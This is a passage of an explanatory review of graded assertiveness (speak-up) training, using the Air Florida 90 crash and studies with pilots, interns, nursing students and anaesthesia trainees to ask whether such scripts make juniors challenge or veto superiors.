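# Does graded assertiveness training make junior crew members challenge their superiors?

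## Speak-up scripts: what they teach and how their effects are measured

Graded assertiveness training teaches junior crew members to voice a concern in set steps, each firmer than the last. The early steps are usually observations or questions, and the last is a demand to stop or an act that stops the danger. Airlines teach it as a module of crew resource management (CRM), the teamwork training that pilots receive alongside technical training, and hospitals have since adopted it. It is meant to counter the authority gradient, the difference in rank and standing that makes a junior reluctant to contradict a senior.

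A junior who sees a mistake can challenge it or veto it. A challenge is an explicit statement to a colleague or superior that something is wrong and should change, such as a copilot telling the captain to turn. A veto stops the action whether or not the superior agrees, as when the copilot takes the controls and turns. The scripts mostly teach people to challenge. Whether they also make people more willing to veto is a separate question, and it is the one that matters for a low-ranking approver who would have to block the use of force recommended by an automated system.

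### Air Florida Flight 90

The usual teaching example is the crash of a Boeing 737 on 13 January 1982. The plane took off from Washington National Airport in snow, barely climbed, struck the 14th Street Bridge and fell into the Potomac River. The crash killed 74 of the 79 people on board and four people in vehicles on the bridge. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982), includes the cockpit conversation.

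Ground staff finished deicing the aircraft at 15:10, and it then waited in the snow until almost 16:00 for its takeoff clearance. While they waited, the first officer (the copilot) told the captain that the wing on his side had a quarter to half an inch on it. He called deicing "a losing battle" that gives "a false feeling of security". He also played down the risk, saying the wingtips would shed it once the aircraft picked up speed. *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, by Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quotes an exchange from shortly after the clearance, in which the first officer suggested checking the tops of the wings again and the captain replied that they would get to go in a minute.

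Twelve seconds after the engines spooled up for takeoff, the first officer, who was flying, looked at the instruments and said, "that don't seem right, does it?" A few seconds later he said that it was not right. The captain answered, "Yes it is, there's eighty," meaning 80 knots. "Naw, I don't think that's right," said the first officer. About nine seconds later he said that maybe it was. When the captain called 120 knots, the first officer said, "I don't know." The aircraft was then 18 knots below the crew's decision speed of 138 knots, up to which they could still safely abandon the takeoff.

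Ice had blocked a sensor, so the crew saw a false reading for engine power. The NTSB gave three probable causes: the crew did not use the engine anti-ice system, they took off with snow or ice on the wings, and the captain did not reject the takeoff when the first officer drew his attention to the readings.

Fischer and her colleague Judith Orasanu, of NASA, read the conversation as a failure of indirect speech. The first officer hinted at a problem without stating what he suspected or what he thought the captain should do. That fits the takeoff roll, where he never asked for a rejected takeoff. It fits the taxi queue less well, because there he quite explicitly proposed checking the wings again, though he did not repeat the proposal. He also wavered about the facts. Nobody can tell from one transcript whether firmer words would have persuaded this captain, or whether the first officer was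 sure enough to use them.

### How juniors soften a warning

There is better evidence that his way of talking was typical. In a NASA study, *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) divided the cockpit transcripts of eight airline accidents, including Air Florida 90, into 1,725 speech acts, which are utterances that do something, such as requesting, reporting or acknowledging. They then graded the wording by its mitigation, the linguists' term for softening an utterance so that it is less likely to offend. For example, "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is mitigated, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" is highly mitigated. At the other end of the scale is an aggravated level, where the speaker adds "listen" and "damn". Six airline crew members graded 31 sample utterances and agreed with the researchers 80%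 of the time, which only just met the usual standard for such a scale.

The team formed its hypotheses on two transcripts and tested them on the other six. Crew members softened their requests to superiors more than their requests to subordinates. The difference was clear in the six test transcripts (p = 0.009) but not in the other two (p = 0.32). Requests became blunter once the whole crew recognised an emergency. New topics were more likely to go unanswered when they were raised softly. The more softly a crew member put a suggestion, the less likely the captain was to approve it (p = 0.008, from 62 suggestions).

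That last result is the main empirical argument for teaching firmer language, but captains may have rejected the softer suggestions because the case for them was weak. A junior who is unsure of the facts will probably speak softly and also have a weaker case. Goguen and colleagues also chose transcripts that contained a breakdown in crew coordination, and they had no safe flights for comparison. They wrote that accident transcripts could not show whether training juniors to speak more directly would improve performance, and they recommended testing this in a simulator.

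Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, removed part of the difficulty by holding the error constant. They gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines short descriptions of eight incidents and asked them to write exactly what they would say. Captains read about a first officer's mistake, and first officers read about the same mistake by a captain. In one incident, the aircraft is cruising at 31,000 feet, the weather radar shows heavy precipitation 25 miles ahead, and the other pilot is holding his course.

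Captains mostly wrote commands, while first officers mostly wrote hints, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean," which point to a problem and leave the remedy to the captain. First officers used hints about three times as often as captains did, and captains used commands three times as often as first officers did. Fischer's *Variation in Crew Communication* similarly found that commands made up 36% of captains' requests and 10% of first officers'.

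Higher risk narrowed the gap in directness between captains and first officers but did not close it. In the high-risk incidents, the captains' share of commands rose from 47% to 63%. Among first officers, the more direct kinds of request together rose from 24% to 47%, but hints remained the most common single choice. First officers also became more indirect in these incidents when the captain's error was embarrassing. A further 376 pilots from three European countries showed a weaker form of the same pattern, though first officers from one country switched mainly to commands when risk was high. In a comparison of male and female US pilots, rank explained the choice of wording but gender did not.

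Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 pilots to rate how effectively each wording would get them to act. The results fit poorly with the accident transcripts, because captains rated hints from first officers as more effective than commands from them. The wording that both ranks rated highly was what the researchers call a crew obligation statement, for example "I think we need to deviate right about now." Giving a reason raised the rating of any request without making it seem less direct.

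The favourable view of hints is open to some doubt. The researchers defined an effective remark as one that suited the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate", so the ratings partly measured politeness. The raters also knew there was a mistake, because their task was to imagine having just made it. A captain in flight who hears that a radar return looks mean must first work out that the remark is a correction. So although the ratings are good evidence about tone, they are weak evidence about whether captains would understand a hint. The two lines of research agree reasonably well that a junior does best with a middle course of naming the action, giving the reason and saying "we".

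The study is also limited as evidence about graded scripts because the pilots wrote only their opening remark. Fischer says she does not know what first officers would do if the captain ignored it, and she suggests that training could cover follow-up strategies for that case.

### Five steps in a challenge

Before using a script, a junior has to notice that something is off, judge that it is wrong and that it matters, and decide to speak. The junior then has to find the words and persist if the answer is poor. A failure at any of these five steps looks the same from outside, because the error goes uncorrected.

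Fischer separates pilots who do not notice a problem from pilots who notice one but fail to communicate it effectively, and studies only the second group. Accident statistics often combine the two groups. She cites an NTSB review of 37 major US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The reviewers identified "monitoring or challenging" errors in three quarters of the accidents. That category includes both a first officer who never looked at the altimeter and one who looked but kept quiet.

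*Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) reviews 26 studies and presents a model of how staff come to speak up. They must first perceive a risk to the patient, and this perception varies with profession. In one study, physicians rated the potential harm in common clinical scenarios lower than nurses did. Staff are readier to speak when the situation is clear. They also weigh whether speaking up will do any good and whether it could bring reprisals or make them look incompetent. Nurses in one study regarded raising a concern as high in risk and low in benefit. Staff who decide to speak then use tactics such as collecting facts, explaining their good intentions or picking the right person to tell.

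A script mainly gives a junior the words to use. It may also help with persisting, because the junior knows beforehand what to say after a brush-off. It may make it a little easier to decide to speak if everyone in the unit recognises the phrases and treats them as routine. It can do almost nothing to help a junior notice an error, and some trainees in later experiments missed the staged error altogether. A script could therefore succeed in teaching the words and still leave the rate of corrected errors about the same. The first officer of Flight 90 noticed a problem and spoke up, but he fell short somewhere in judging it, wording his concern or persisting.

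### The scripts

Assertiveness training is older than its use in cockpits. Linde, Goguen and Devenish, in *Communication Training for Aircrews*, trace it to behaviourist psychology, whose practitioners tried to change what people do without looking for underlying causes. The NTSB recommended it for airline crews after several accidents. Linde and colleagues reviewed the available programmes for NASA and found no properly validated ones in use. They also objected that the courses dealt with the individual's style and needs when the problem was how a crew works together. The scripts below partly answer this objection because each ties the words to a shared task and a particular danger.

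In the cockpit, the **two-challenge rule** belongs with the drills for incapacitation. A pilot who has had a small stroke may still be sitting upright with both hands on the controls, so a colleague needs a quick way to detect the problem. The monitoring pilot calls out a deviation, such as a descent below the planned path, and calls again if the other pilot doesn't reply properly. After a second failure to respond, the monitoring pilot presumes that the other is incapacitated and takes control.

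The drill is clever because it depends on the captain's silence, so the junior does not have to win an argument and rank does not matter. This also limits it, because a captain who answers, even wrongly, is not incapacitated. The captain of Flight 90 answered at once, so the drill in its strict form would not have started.

The hospital version also has two challenges but ends differently. In *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says that a team member whose first assertion gets no response must voice the concern at least twice. The person challenged must acknowledge the concern. If the outcome is still unacceptable, the challenger takes "a stronger course of action" by going to the supervisor and on up the chain of command, and telling the whole team that someone has asked for further input. AHRQ advises reserving the rule for situations with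 a high risk of harm.

In AHRQ's example, an aide sees a colleague deliver a regular meal to a woman who needs soft food after having a tooth out. The aide objects, he points to the menu card, she objects again and gives the reason, and he takes the tray back to ask his supervisor. The stakes are low, the two are roughly equal in rank, and the meal can be delayed. Escalation works when there is time to find someone senior, but Flight 90's first officer had about twenty seconds between his first doubt and his last.

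The name "two-challenge rule" therefore covers both a rule that ends in a veto and one that ends in an appeal. AHRQ provides for a veto separately, through the power to "stop the line". Any team member who discovers an essential safety breach may halt the work immediately, though never lightly. A hospital can teach the two challenges thoroughly and barely mention this power.

**CUS** is a script of three phrases: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". A nurse might say, "I'm concerned that this patient is allergic to penicillin. I'm uncomfortable giving the dose. This is a safety issue." People can remember the script under stress, and colleagues who have taken the same course recognise the third phrase as a signal to stop and listen. The script doesn't include a proposed action, so the nurse still has to add one.

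**PACE** stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency action. On Flight 90 the probe might have been, "What do you make of those engine readings?" The alert states the problem, as in "Those readings are wrong for takeoff power." The challenge objects to the current course of action and proposes another, as in "Captain, we don't have the power. Reject the takeoff." For the emergency action, the first officer, who was flying, would have closed the throttles himself. What he actually said fell between a probe and an alert.

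**Advocacy-inquiry.** The speaker states what he or she sees and thinks, then asks for the other person's reasoning. With the storm ahead, a first officer could say, "I see heavy precipitation on our track and I think we should turn. How do you see it?" Unlike the other scripts, this one structures a single remark and has no built-in escalation. It fits fairly well with what the pilots in the rating study liked, a clear proposal with a reason. The closing question can expose a misunderstanding on either side, but it also gives a hurried superior an easy way to say no.

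These all fall on one scale of firmness, and the storm incident shows the whole range. The first six wordings in the table are Fischer and Orasanu's examples, ordered from least to most direct. The last two extend the scale to the point where talking stops.

| Level | What the first officer says or does | What it leaves to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | Whether there is anything to do at all |
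| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | Whether to act on a junior's opinion |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | The direction, and in effect the decision |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | Whether to accept the proposal |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | How to turn, and little else |
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | Whether to obey a subordinate |
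| Final warning | "Turn now, or I am taking control." | A few seconds |
| Takeover | "I have control," and the first officer turns the aircraft. | Nothing |

At the scenario's speed, the storm is about three and a half minutes away, which leaves time to go through several rows but not to linger on each. Every row down to the final warning is a challenge or something short of one, and only the takeover is a veto.

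### How researchers judge the training

Training evaluators commonly use Donald Kirkpatrick's four-level framework. Reactions are what trainees think of the course. Learning is what they know or can do at the end, and often includes their attitudes. Behaviour is what they do afterwards on the job. It requires transfer, which means using a skill later and in a different setting from where they learned it. Results are the effects on the organisation, which in this field means fewer errors, injuries or crashes. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) used the framework to review 28 accounts of CRM training. It reported good reactions, mixed findings on learning and behaviour, and no way to tell whether safety had improved.

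The levels are harder to separate in practice. In a typical experiment on speaking up, a confederate (an actor or colleague who plays a scripted part) takes the senior role in a simulator and makes a planned error, and the researchers record what the junior does. This measures real behaviour, which a questionnaire cannot do. But if the simulation takes place in the training centre on the afternoon of the course, when trainees have just heard a lecture about challenging seniors, it is closer to a test of learning than to evidence of how they behave during ordinary work on the ward.

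Questionnaires can show whether pilots agree in general that a copilot may question the captain, but they show little about the words the copilot would use. Surveys of pilots' attitudes had found US crews less hierarchical than European ones, and Fischer and Orasanu expected the same pattern in pilots' written responses to incidents. Instead, rank made a bigger difference to what US pilots wrote than to what European pilots wrote.

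Researchers score these challenges with the Advocacy-Inquiry Scale, which grades how explicit and firm a challenge is. Raters usually work from a recording. Silence scores 1, an oblique remark 2, a plain statement of concern or a plain question 3, repeated attempts that open a discussion 4, and a crisp combination of advocacy and inquiry 5. A modified version adds a sixth level for taking over. The scale mostly measures wording and persistence, so a trainee who never noticed the error gets the same 1 as one who noticed but was afraid to speak. Researchers have to ask afterwards to tell the two apart.

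Studies use different scales, so comparing or pooling their results requires a common unit. This is usually the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Suppose that eight untrained juniors score 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 on the modified scale, an average of 3.0, and eight trained juniors score 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4, an average of 3.375. The standard deviation pooled across both groups is 0.75. The standardised mean difference is 0.375 divided by 0.75, which is 0.5, a medium effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average trained junior would score higher than about 69% of the untrained ones.

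With groups this small, though, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in three, which is one reason to pool studies. The number also doesn't show where on the scale the gain occurred. In the example, two people moved from an indirect remark to something clearer or from a single remark to a discussion, and none of the sixteen took over.

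## Experiments that measure attitude and behaviour separately

After a course, a junior may sincerely agree that copilots and nurses should challenge their superiors, and still say nothing when a superior makes a mistake. Researchers can see this only if they measure both attitude, usually with a questionnaire, and behaviour, usually with an observed task. Many evaluations use only a questionnaire. In *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) reviewed 14 programmes meant to help hospital staff speak up or feel safe doing so, and found mixed results and a shortage of objective measures. Okuyama and colleagues describe two training studies in which interns and residents spoke up more afterwards, and three in which more participants felt able to speak up.

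### What practice adds

The experiment usually cited on this point comes from *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* (Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker, 1996), which reports three studies with students. Earlier research on assertiveness had mostly concerned people in therapy. Smith-Jentsch and colleagues wanted a definition that suited a team at work, so they picked behaviours that other research had linked to better team decisions: giving a teammate feedback, raising ambiguities and possible problems, stating an opinion and holding to it, offering solutions, initiating action, and offering or asking for help. The list includes most of what the scripts teach, and "initiating action" is the item closest to a veto.

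The first study gave 149 college students a team decision-making task. Assertiveness had several dimensions, and only some were related to performance on the task. The behaviours on the researchers' list were related to directiveness and independence, but largely unrelated to defending one's own interests or to social assertiveness. A person who argues over a restaurant bill, or who talks easily to strangers, may therefore still keep quiet when a team leader makes a mistake.

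A study of 225 business students compared different measures of the same assertive responses, including the students' own reports and ratings by their teammates. How well the measures agreed depended on whether the questions described personal life, strangers or work. The researchers concluded that anyone choosing people for a team should ask only about directiveness and independence in team settings. Similarly, a rise in general assertiveness scores after a course may have little bearing on what happens in a cockpit.

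The training experiment compared attitude training with skill training in 60 college students. Skill training typically demonstrates assertive and unassertive behaviour, followed by practice and feedback. Both approaches improved attitudes towards assertiveness in team members, but behaviour changed only with practice and feedback. From the questionnaire alone, a researcher would have concluded that the attitude training worked.

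Smith-Jentsch and colleagues call practice and feedback "essential", which is probably a little strong for a sample of 60. Even with only two groups of 30, the experiment would have needed a true effect of about 0.7 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detecting it, so it could have missed a modest effect of lectures on behaviour. It is safer to conclude that practice and feedback produced a gain large enough to show up in a small sample and lectures did not. The setting also matters, because a student in an experiment has little to lose by contradicting a teammate, whereas a copilot may have to fly with the same captain again next week.

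The finding is inconvenient for employers because lectures are cheap and, as Smith-Jentsch and colleagues point out, trainers are often not specialists and may be uncomfortable running role-plays or criticising someone's performance. A lecture may well be enough if the aim is only to persuade people that juniors should speak up.

The NTSB favoured practice after a crash in January 2009, when an ATR 42 cargo aircraft hit the ground short of the runway at Lubbock, Texas. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation, the flaps did not extend properly during an approach in icing conditions, with the first officer flying. Both pilots had learned to respond to this with a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. The first officer asked the captain whether she should go around, and he dismissed the question. At 700 feet he took the controls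 and continued the approach. She was still worried but did not ask again.

She later told investigators that her question had been a way of saying she wanted to go around "without stepping on toes". She said she had trusted that the captain had a good reason, and she did not know why she had said nothing more. Other captains who had flown with her said she did not seem to have a problem standing up for something in the cockpit. The NTSB noted that her CRM course had included no role-playing and recommended that the US aviation regulator require role-play or simulator exercises for first officers, along with training for captains in supporting them. One crash cannot show that role-play would have made her ask twice, but this one does show that a general willingness to speak up may do little against a captain with nearly seven times as many flying hours.

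### Later tests with interns, nursing students and anaesthesia teams

O'Connor, Byrne and colleagues (2013), in *Excuse me*, evaluated a course that included no rehearsal. It was for interns, doctors in their first year after medical school, at University Hospital Galway in Ireland. The interns' timetable allowed 90 minutes for it. In groups of 6 to 12, they heard a short talk on human error and learned communication techniques adapted from aviation. They then watched and discussed four films in which senior doctors described difficult situations from their own time as juniors and what they could have done better.

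The 110 interns who attended rated the course 4.35 out of 5 on average. To measure behaviour, O'Connor and colleagues used two exercises with actors. In one, the intern had to tell a patient that the surgeon had started a hernia operation on the wrong side. In the other, the intern had to tell a woman that her father had died unexpectedly during heart surgery. A psychologist watched and marked each behaviour on a checklist as not done, partially done or well done. A control group of interns had not taken the course. The table gives average scores, with the number of interns in brackets.

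| Measure | Before the course | After the course | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | 44.68 (47) | 59.22 (66) | 43.85 (17) |
| Attitude to speaking up about stress | 3.91 (46) | 3.88 (67) | 3.81 (17) |
| Attitude to speaking up to seniors | 2.79 (46) | 3.27 (67) | 2.98 (17) |
| Exercise: admitting the error | 23.45 (11) | 21.04 (23) | 21.07 (14) |
| Exercise: breaking bad news | 27.63 (19) | 27.65 (20) | 25.37 (8) |

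The interns clearly learned the material, but the evidence that their attitudes changed is weaker than the summary "attitudes improved" implies. The table shows a statistically significant rise in the score for speaking up to seniors, but its "before" column contains only interns who did not fill in the second questionnaire. Among the 46 who answered both times, the average rose from 2.97 to 3.20, which chance could explain. Those 46 had also started higher than the interns who answered only once, so part of the gap in the table may come from who replied. The control group did not differ significantly from either column.

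Neither exercise showed a significant effect. The interns who did the error exercise after the course scored lower than those who did it before, and about the same as the control group. In the bad-news exercise, the before and after averages were practically identical. A study with small groups can miss a modest gain, but these averages show no sign of one.

The bigger problem is that neither exercise required the intern to challenge a superior. In the error exercise, the surgeon had already made the mistake, and the intern only had to explain it to the patient. The course had not explicitly covered breaking bad news either. O'Connor and colleagues chose these exercises to see whether the lessons would carry over to other situations where communication matters. So the null result is evidence against broad transfer, but it is almost no evidence of whether these interns would challenge a consultant.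 O'Connor and colleagues also mention a much more direct test from the 1980s, in which airline captains in a simulator pretended to be incapacitated on the final approach. A quarter of the aircraft "crashed" because the copilot did not take over.

O'Connor and colleagues concluded that lasting change would need deliberate practice. That fits the results of the 1996 student experiment, but their own study could not test it because no group practised.

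A workshop for nursing students in Japan did include role-play, again within 90 minutes. In *Evaluating the impact of an assertiveness communication training programme*, Omura, Levett-Jones and Stone (2018) rolled dice at each of two institutions to decide which class would fill in the questionnaires after the workshop and which would do so beforehand, as the control group. Of 150 eligible students, 123 replied. They read three scenarios in which a nurse might need to raise a safety concern and answered yes or no to whether they would speak up. The scenarios were built around hierarchy, teamwork and differences in knowledge or experience.

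After the workshop, 74% of students said they would speak up in all three scenarios, compared with 61% in the control group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). Scores on a general assertiveness questionnaire, which runs from −90 to +90, averaged −10.7 after the workshop and −17.6 in the control group (p = 0.09). Students who had taken the workshop had slightly more favourable attitudes to speaking up (p = 0.17), and the two groups hardly differed in how easy they thought it would be. However, the workshop students believed less strongly that doctors, senior nurses and colleagues would approve of their speaking up (p = 0.10). That could be chance, or the workshop's discussions may have made them more aware of the hierarchy.

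Omura and colleagues did not observe behaviour, so their study cannot show a gap between attitude and behaviour. It does show that a question about intentions can leave little room for improvement. In the control group, 91% already said they would speak up in at least two of the three scenarios, and nobody in either group answered no to all three.

Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022), in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting*, tested two-person anaesthesia teams in a simulation. Grande, Knill and colleagues (2017) had presented the project earlier in a poster, *U can't touch this*. Each team anaesthetised a manikin in an operating theatre twice in a row, and each time a confederate playing a doctor deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. Between the two rounds, 12 teams received information about hygiene. Another eight received the same information plus a short session on speaking up,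 in which they reflected on what held them back and learned a simple script. The researchers coded the video recordings for challenges and used a survey to measure, among other things, how confident participants were that they would speak up.

In the first round, before any training, nobody challenged the doctor, although confidence was already high at 5.5 out of 7. This is the clearest gap between attitude and behaviour in these experiments. In the second round, the teams with the extra session spoke up 13% more than the others, but confidence did not change in either group.

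Here behaviour changed and the questionnaire results did not, the reverse of what happened with the attitude lessons in 1996. The result is fragile because Schmutz and colleagues report no significance test in their abstract and do not explain what the 13% is a percentage of. If it is a share of teams, one team out of eight would be 12.5%. They also measured the second round straight after the session, and they say that long-term effects need further study. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a somewhat similar result from a study by Thomas and colleagues, in which trained teams showed more inquiry, information sharing and assertion than a control group during a simulated resuscitation.

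### Why answers are easier to change than actions

Answering a questionnaire about speaking up is easier than speaking up. One item that O'Connor and colleagues used states that junior team members should not question senior colleagues' decisions in routine situations. An intern needs only an opinion to disagree with it, and can form that opinion in an hour from a good lecture. To challenge a senior colleague at work, the intern also has to notice an error, judge how serious it is, find the words and persist after a brush-off.

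The intern also knows which answer the teachers want, having just watched four senior doctors explain why juniors should speak up. The intern may sincerely agree, but evaluators often hand out the form at the end of the session, when the arguments are fresh, so it partly tests memory. After one programme in O'Donovan and McAuliffe's review, 78% of participants believed they were better able to question people in authority, which reflects how they felt about the course as much as what they would do. O'Connor and colleagues waited longer, three to eight weeks according to their timeline, and found a modest gain in attitude.

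The wish to please cannot be the whole explanation, because people sometimes give unflattering answers. In *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital*, students read about a case of missed hand disinfection. They rated the risk to the patient as severe, but their own likelihood of speaking up averaged only 2.3, and their discomfort 6.0. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, a study of doctors and nurses in cancer care, the share who said they would speak up ranged from 45% to 96% depending on the incident, and was lowest for missed hand disinfection. These results make the silence of the anaesthesia teams in the first round less surprising. They also suggest that people rate themselves as more likely to speak up when asked in general than when asked about a specific incident.

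Discomfort with speaking up is probably a large part of what a lecture fails to change. In the cancer care study, staff of lower rank found the decision to speak up harder and the prospect more uncomfortable. Rank by itself did not make them hesitant once the analysis accounted for these feelings. Potential harm to the patient predicted willingness to speak up only slightly more strongly than discomfort did. Similarly, in a study of 249 UK airline pilots, which the NTSB cited after the Lubbock crash, nearly 40% of first officers said they had more than once failed to tell a captain about a safety concern, for reasons that included avoiding conflict and deferring to the captain's experience.

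A lecture can persuade a junior that the harm is real, but it seems less likely to reduce the discomfort of contradicting a consultant. Saying the words aloud several times in a safe setting might. This would explain why practice mattered in the 1996 experiment, but it is an inference. The cancer care study involved no training, so it cannot show whether rehearsal reduces discomfort.

Another possible explanation is that researchers collect far more data on attitudes than on behaviour. Participants can report their attitudes on a form, but each observation of behaviour needs an actor, a room and a trained rater. O'Connor and colleagues had attitude scores from 67 interns after the course, but scores on the error exercise from only 23. Even if a course had the same effect on both, the attitude result would be more likely to reach significance.

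### Whether attitude has to change first

Some researchers would accept all of this and still defend courses that change only attitudes. Omura and colleagues built their study on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people act on their intentions. Those intentions depend on whether people believe that the act is good, that people who matter to them would approve, and that they are able to do it. Omura and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 185 studies which found that intention predicts behaviour. On this view, a junior who thinks it improper to challenge a doctor will never use a script, however well drilled, so attitudes must change first.

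Their own data give this some support. Among the nursing students, attitude was the belief most closely tied to intention, with a correlation of 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The expected approval of doctors and colleagues had almost no relation to intention (0.03). But the same questionnaire measured both attitude and intention on the same day, and a student who wants to look like a good nurse will score well on both.

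In the hygiene experiment, the anaesthesia teams were already confident but did not act on it, and when some of them began to speak up, their confidence had not risen. That counts against the idea that a course works by raising confidence, at least among people who start out confident. It does not show that a favourable attitude is unnecessary, because these participants seem to have had one. To test that, researchers would have to drill people who disapprove of challenging superiors and see whether they do it anyway.

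O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a programme by Sayre and colleagues that suggests a middle course. Nurses watched videos in which senior staff said they expected and supported speaking up, much as the Galway interns had watched senior doctors. The nurses then discussed what stopped them and wrote action plans. Their scores improved on both a survey and individual lists of speaking-up behaviours, while a control group's did not. A list of behaviours is weaker evidence than a recorded challenge, but the action plans may have had some of the same effect as rehearsal by making nurses decide in advance what they would do.

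Defenders of these courses can also fairly say that the experiments were too small to detect a realistic change in behaviour. With 11 interns before the course and 23 after it, the error exercise had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about one standard deviation, which is more than the conventional threshold for a large effect. Omura and colleagues planned for 65 students per group, enough to detect half a standard deviation, and got 65 and 58. Their groups differed in assertiveness by about 0.3 standard deviations, and a true effect of that size would reach significance only about 40% of the time in groups like theirs. Their chance was a little lower still, because they allocated whole classes, and students in the same class may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the workshop.

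By the same arithmetic, a study would need about 64 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a medium effect on behaviour, and about 175 per group for an effect of 0.3. The 1996 experiment had 60 students in total, and the hygiene study had 20 teams. Pooling studies is one way round the problem, for both attitudes and behaviour, provided that juniors in each study had a superior to challenge, which would exclude the Galway exercises.

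## Anaesthesia trainees taught to challenge a senior doctor

Anaesthesia trainees work beside senior doctors whose mistakes can kill a patient within minutes. Simulation centres can stage such a mistake with a manikin and a confederate, so trainees have a superior to challenge, which the interns in Galway did not. Two studies of this kind are the best evidence that a script changes what juniors do.

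### Two scenarios with a lesson in between

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) gave 40 trainees a case in a simulated operating theatre in which other team members did things that deserved a challenge. In the debriefing afterwards, instructors taught the trainees the two-challenge rule and advocacy-inquiry. In a second case, the trainees challenged senior physicians more often and with better wording than before, but their challenges to nurses did not improve.

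*Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a published teaching case for anaesthesia residents (doctors in specialist training), shows what such a debriefing can cover. The simulated patient has air trapped in the chest, which presses on the lungs and heart. Afterwards, the residents learn to state the concern, the problem and a solution. If the person in charge ignores them, they use the two-challenge rule, and then the CUS phrases or help from a supervisor.

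Every trainee in the 2009 study received the lesson, so the only measure of its effect is the difference between the first case and the second. By the second case, the trainees had also practised once, knew the room and the manikin, and had learned what the instructors wanted to hear. The errors in that case may also have been easier to spot. Because no group did both cases without the lesson, nobody can say how much of the improvement the lesson caused.

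The trainees did not challenge the nurses more. If they had improved only because they felt more at ease or wanted to please, they should have challenged everyone more, so this is some evidence that the lesson specifically affected how they responded to superiors.

The check is fairly weak, though, because objecting to a nurse may be a different task. O'Donovan and McAuliffe suggest that the trainees did not appreciate the role of the circulating nurse, who supplies the team from outside the sterile area. Okuyama and colleagues describe research that points to another explanation. In that research, junior physicians depended on the help of so-called power nurses and hesitated to refuse their requests even when they strongly disagreed. If that was happening here, the trainees faced an authority gradient with the nurse as well as with the senior doctor, and their lesson covered only the senior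 doctor.

According to O'Donovan and McAuliffe, Pian-Smith and colleagues told the trainees that they would have opportunities to practise speaking up, and therefore expected much higher scores than the trainees got. Because of this prompt, the scores are a poor guide to what the same trainees would do unprompted. The scores were low even with the prompt, which suggests that permission to speak is not enough for a junior to challenge a senior well. Raemer and colleagues used similar tools in a later study and found no significant change.

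Some of the effect may depend on who leads the debriefing. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a study by Dufresne of anaesthesia teams who went through a simulated critical incident. Teams reported less psychological safety, the shared belief that it is safe to take risks in front of colleagues, when the leader made negative judgements about them. They also reported less when the leader balanced advocacy with inquiry in the first ten minutes. An instructor on a course that teaches advocacy-inquiry may therefore make trainees less willing to try the technique by demonstrating it early. But this single study measured the climate of the debriefing, so it doesn't show that trainees learned less.

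### A specific lesson against a general one

The later study included the comparison group that the earlier one lacked. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, taught one group of anaesthesia residents specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision and gave another group only general teamwork training. In a simulated anaesthetic emergency afterwards, the residents who had been taught to challenge a supervisor did better.

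This is stronger evidence than a gain between two scenarios, because the comparison residents had also attended a course and heard about teamwork. General encouragement to work well together therefore probably doesn't explain the difference. The result also fits the 1996 student experiment, in which lectures alone did not change behaviour. In both cases, the people who did better had learned something more specific than the value of speaking up.

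A group can perform better than the other and still perform poorly. Its average rises if residents who would have hinted make one plain statement instead, but in an emergency those residents may still watch the wrong treatment continue. A hospital deciding whether to rely on juniors as a safeguard needs to know how many residents still failed to challenge effectively after the lesson, which can't be worked out from an average.

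AHRQ, which summarises the study on its patient-safety site, suggests that targeted teaching "may be effective at flattening hierarchies" in emergencies. This goes further than the comparison supports, because in a simulation like this one a confederate plays the supervisor, whose rank stays the same whatever the resident has learned. The teaching seems to have made residents better at working against a hierarchy, which is useful, but it would not make a real consultant less intimidating. The supervisor's manner may matter less than expected, since Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, found no significant difference in trainees' challenges between a strict superior and an inclusive one.

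Whether a better challenge helps the patient is a separate question. Scripted errors let researchers score the junior's words fairly, but they can't show how a real senior would respond. Okuyama and colleagues' review cites a study by Kolbe and colleagues in which nurses' speaking up accounted for 18% of the variation in their teams' technical performance. The review presents this as a demonstrated link, but the p-value it gives is 0.17, so chance could easily explain it.

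### The Singapore trial

A third study, at the National University Hospital in Singapore, was designed to avoid several of these problems. The investigators registered it in October 2018 as NCT03707964, and Syfrah (2018), a site that republishes trial registrations, describes the plan in some detail.

The 25 participants were junior doctors in their second year after graduation and final-phase medical students. The investigators randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had a standard session on advanced cardiac life support, the treatment of a patient whose heart has stopped or is about to. One group also learned about crisis resource management (the hospital form of CRM), the thinking skills needed to monitor and challenge a superior, and some tools for resolving conflict.

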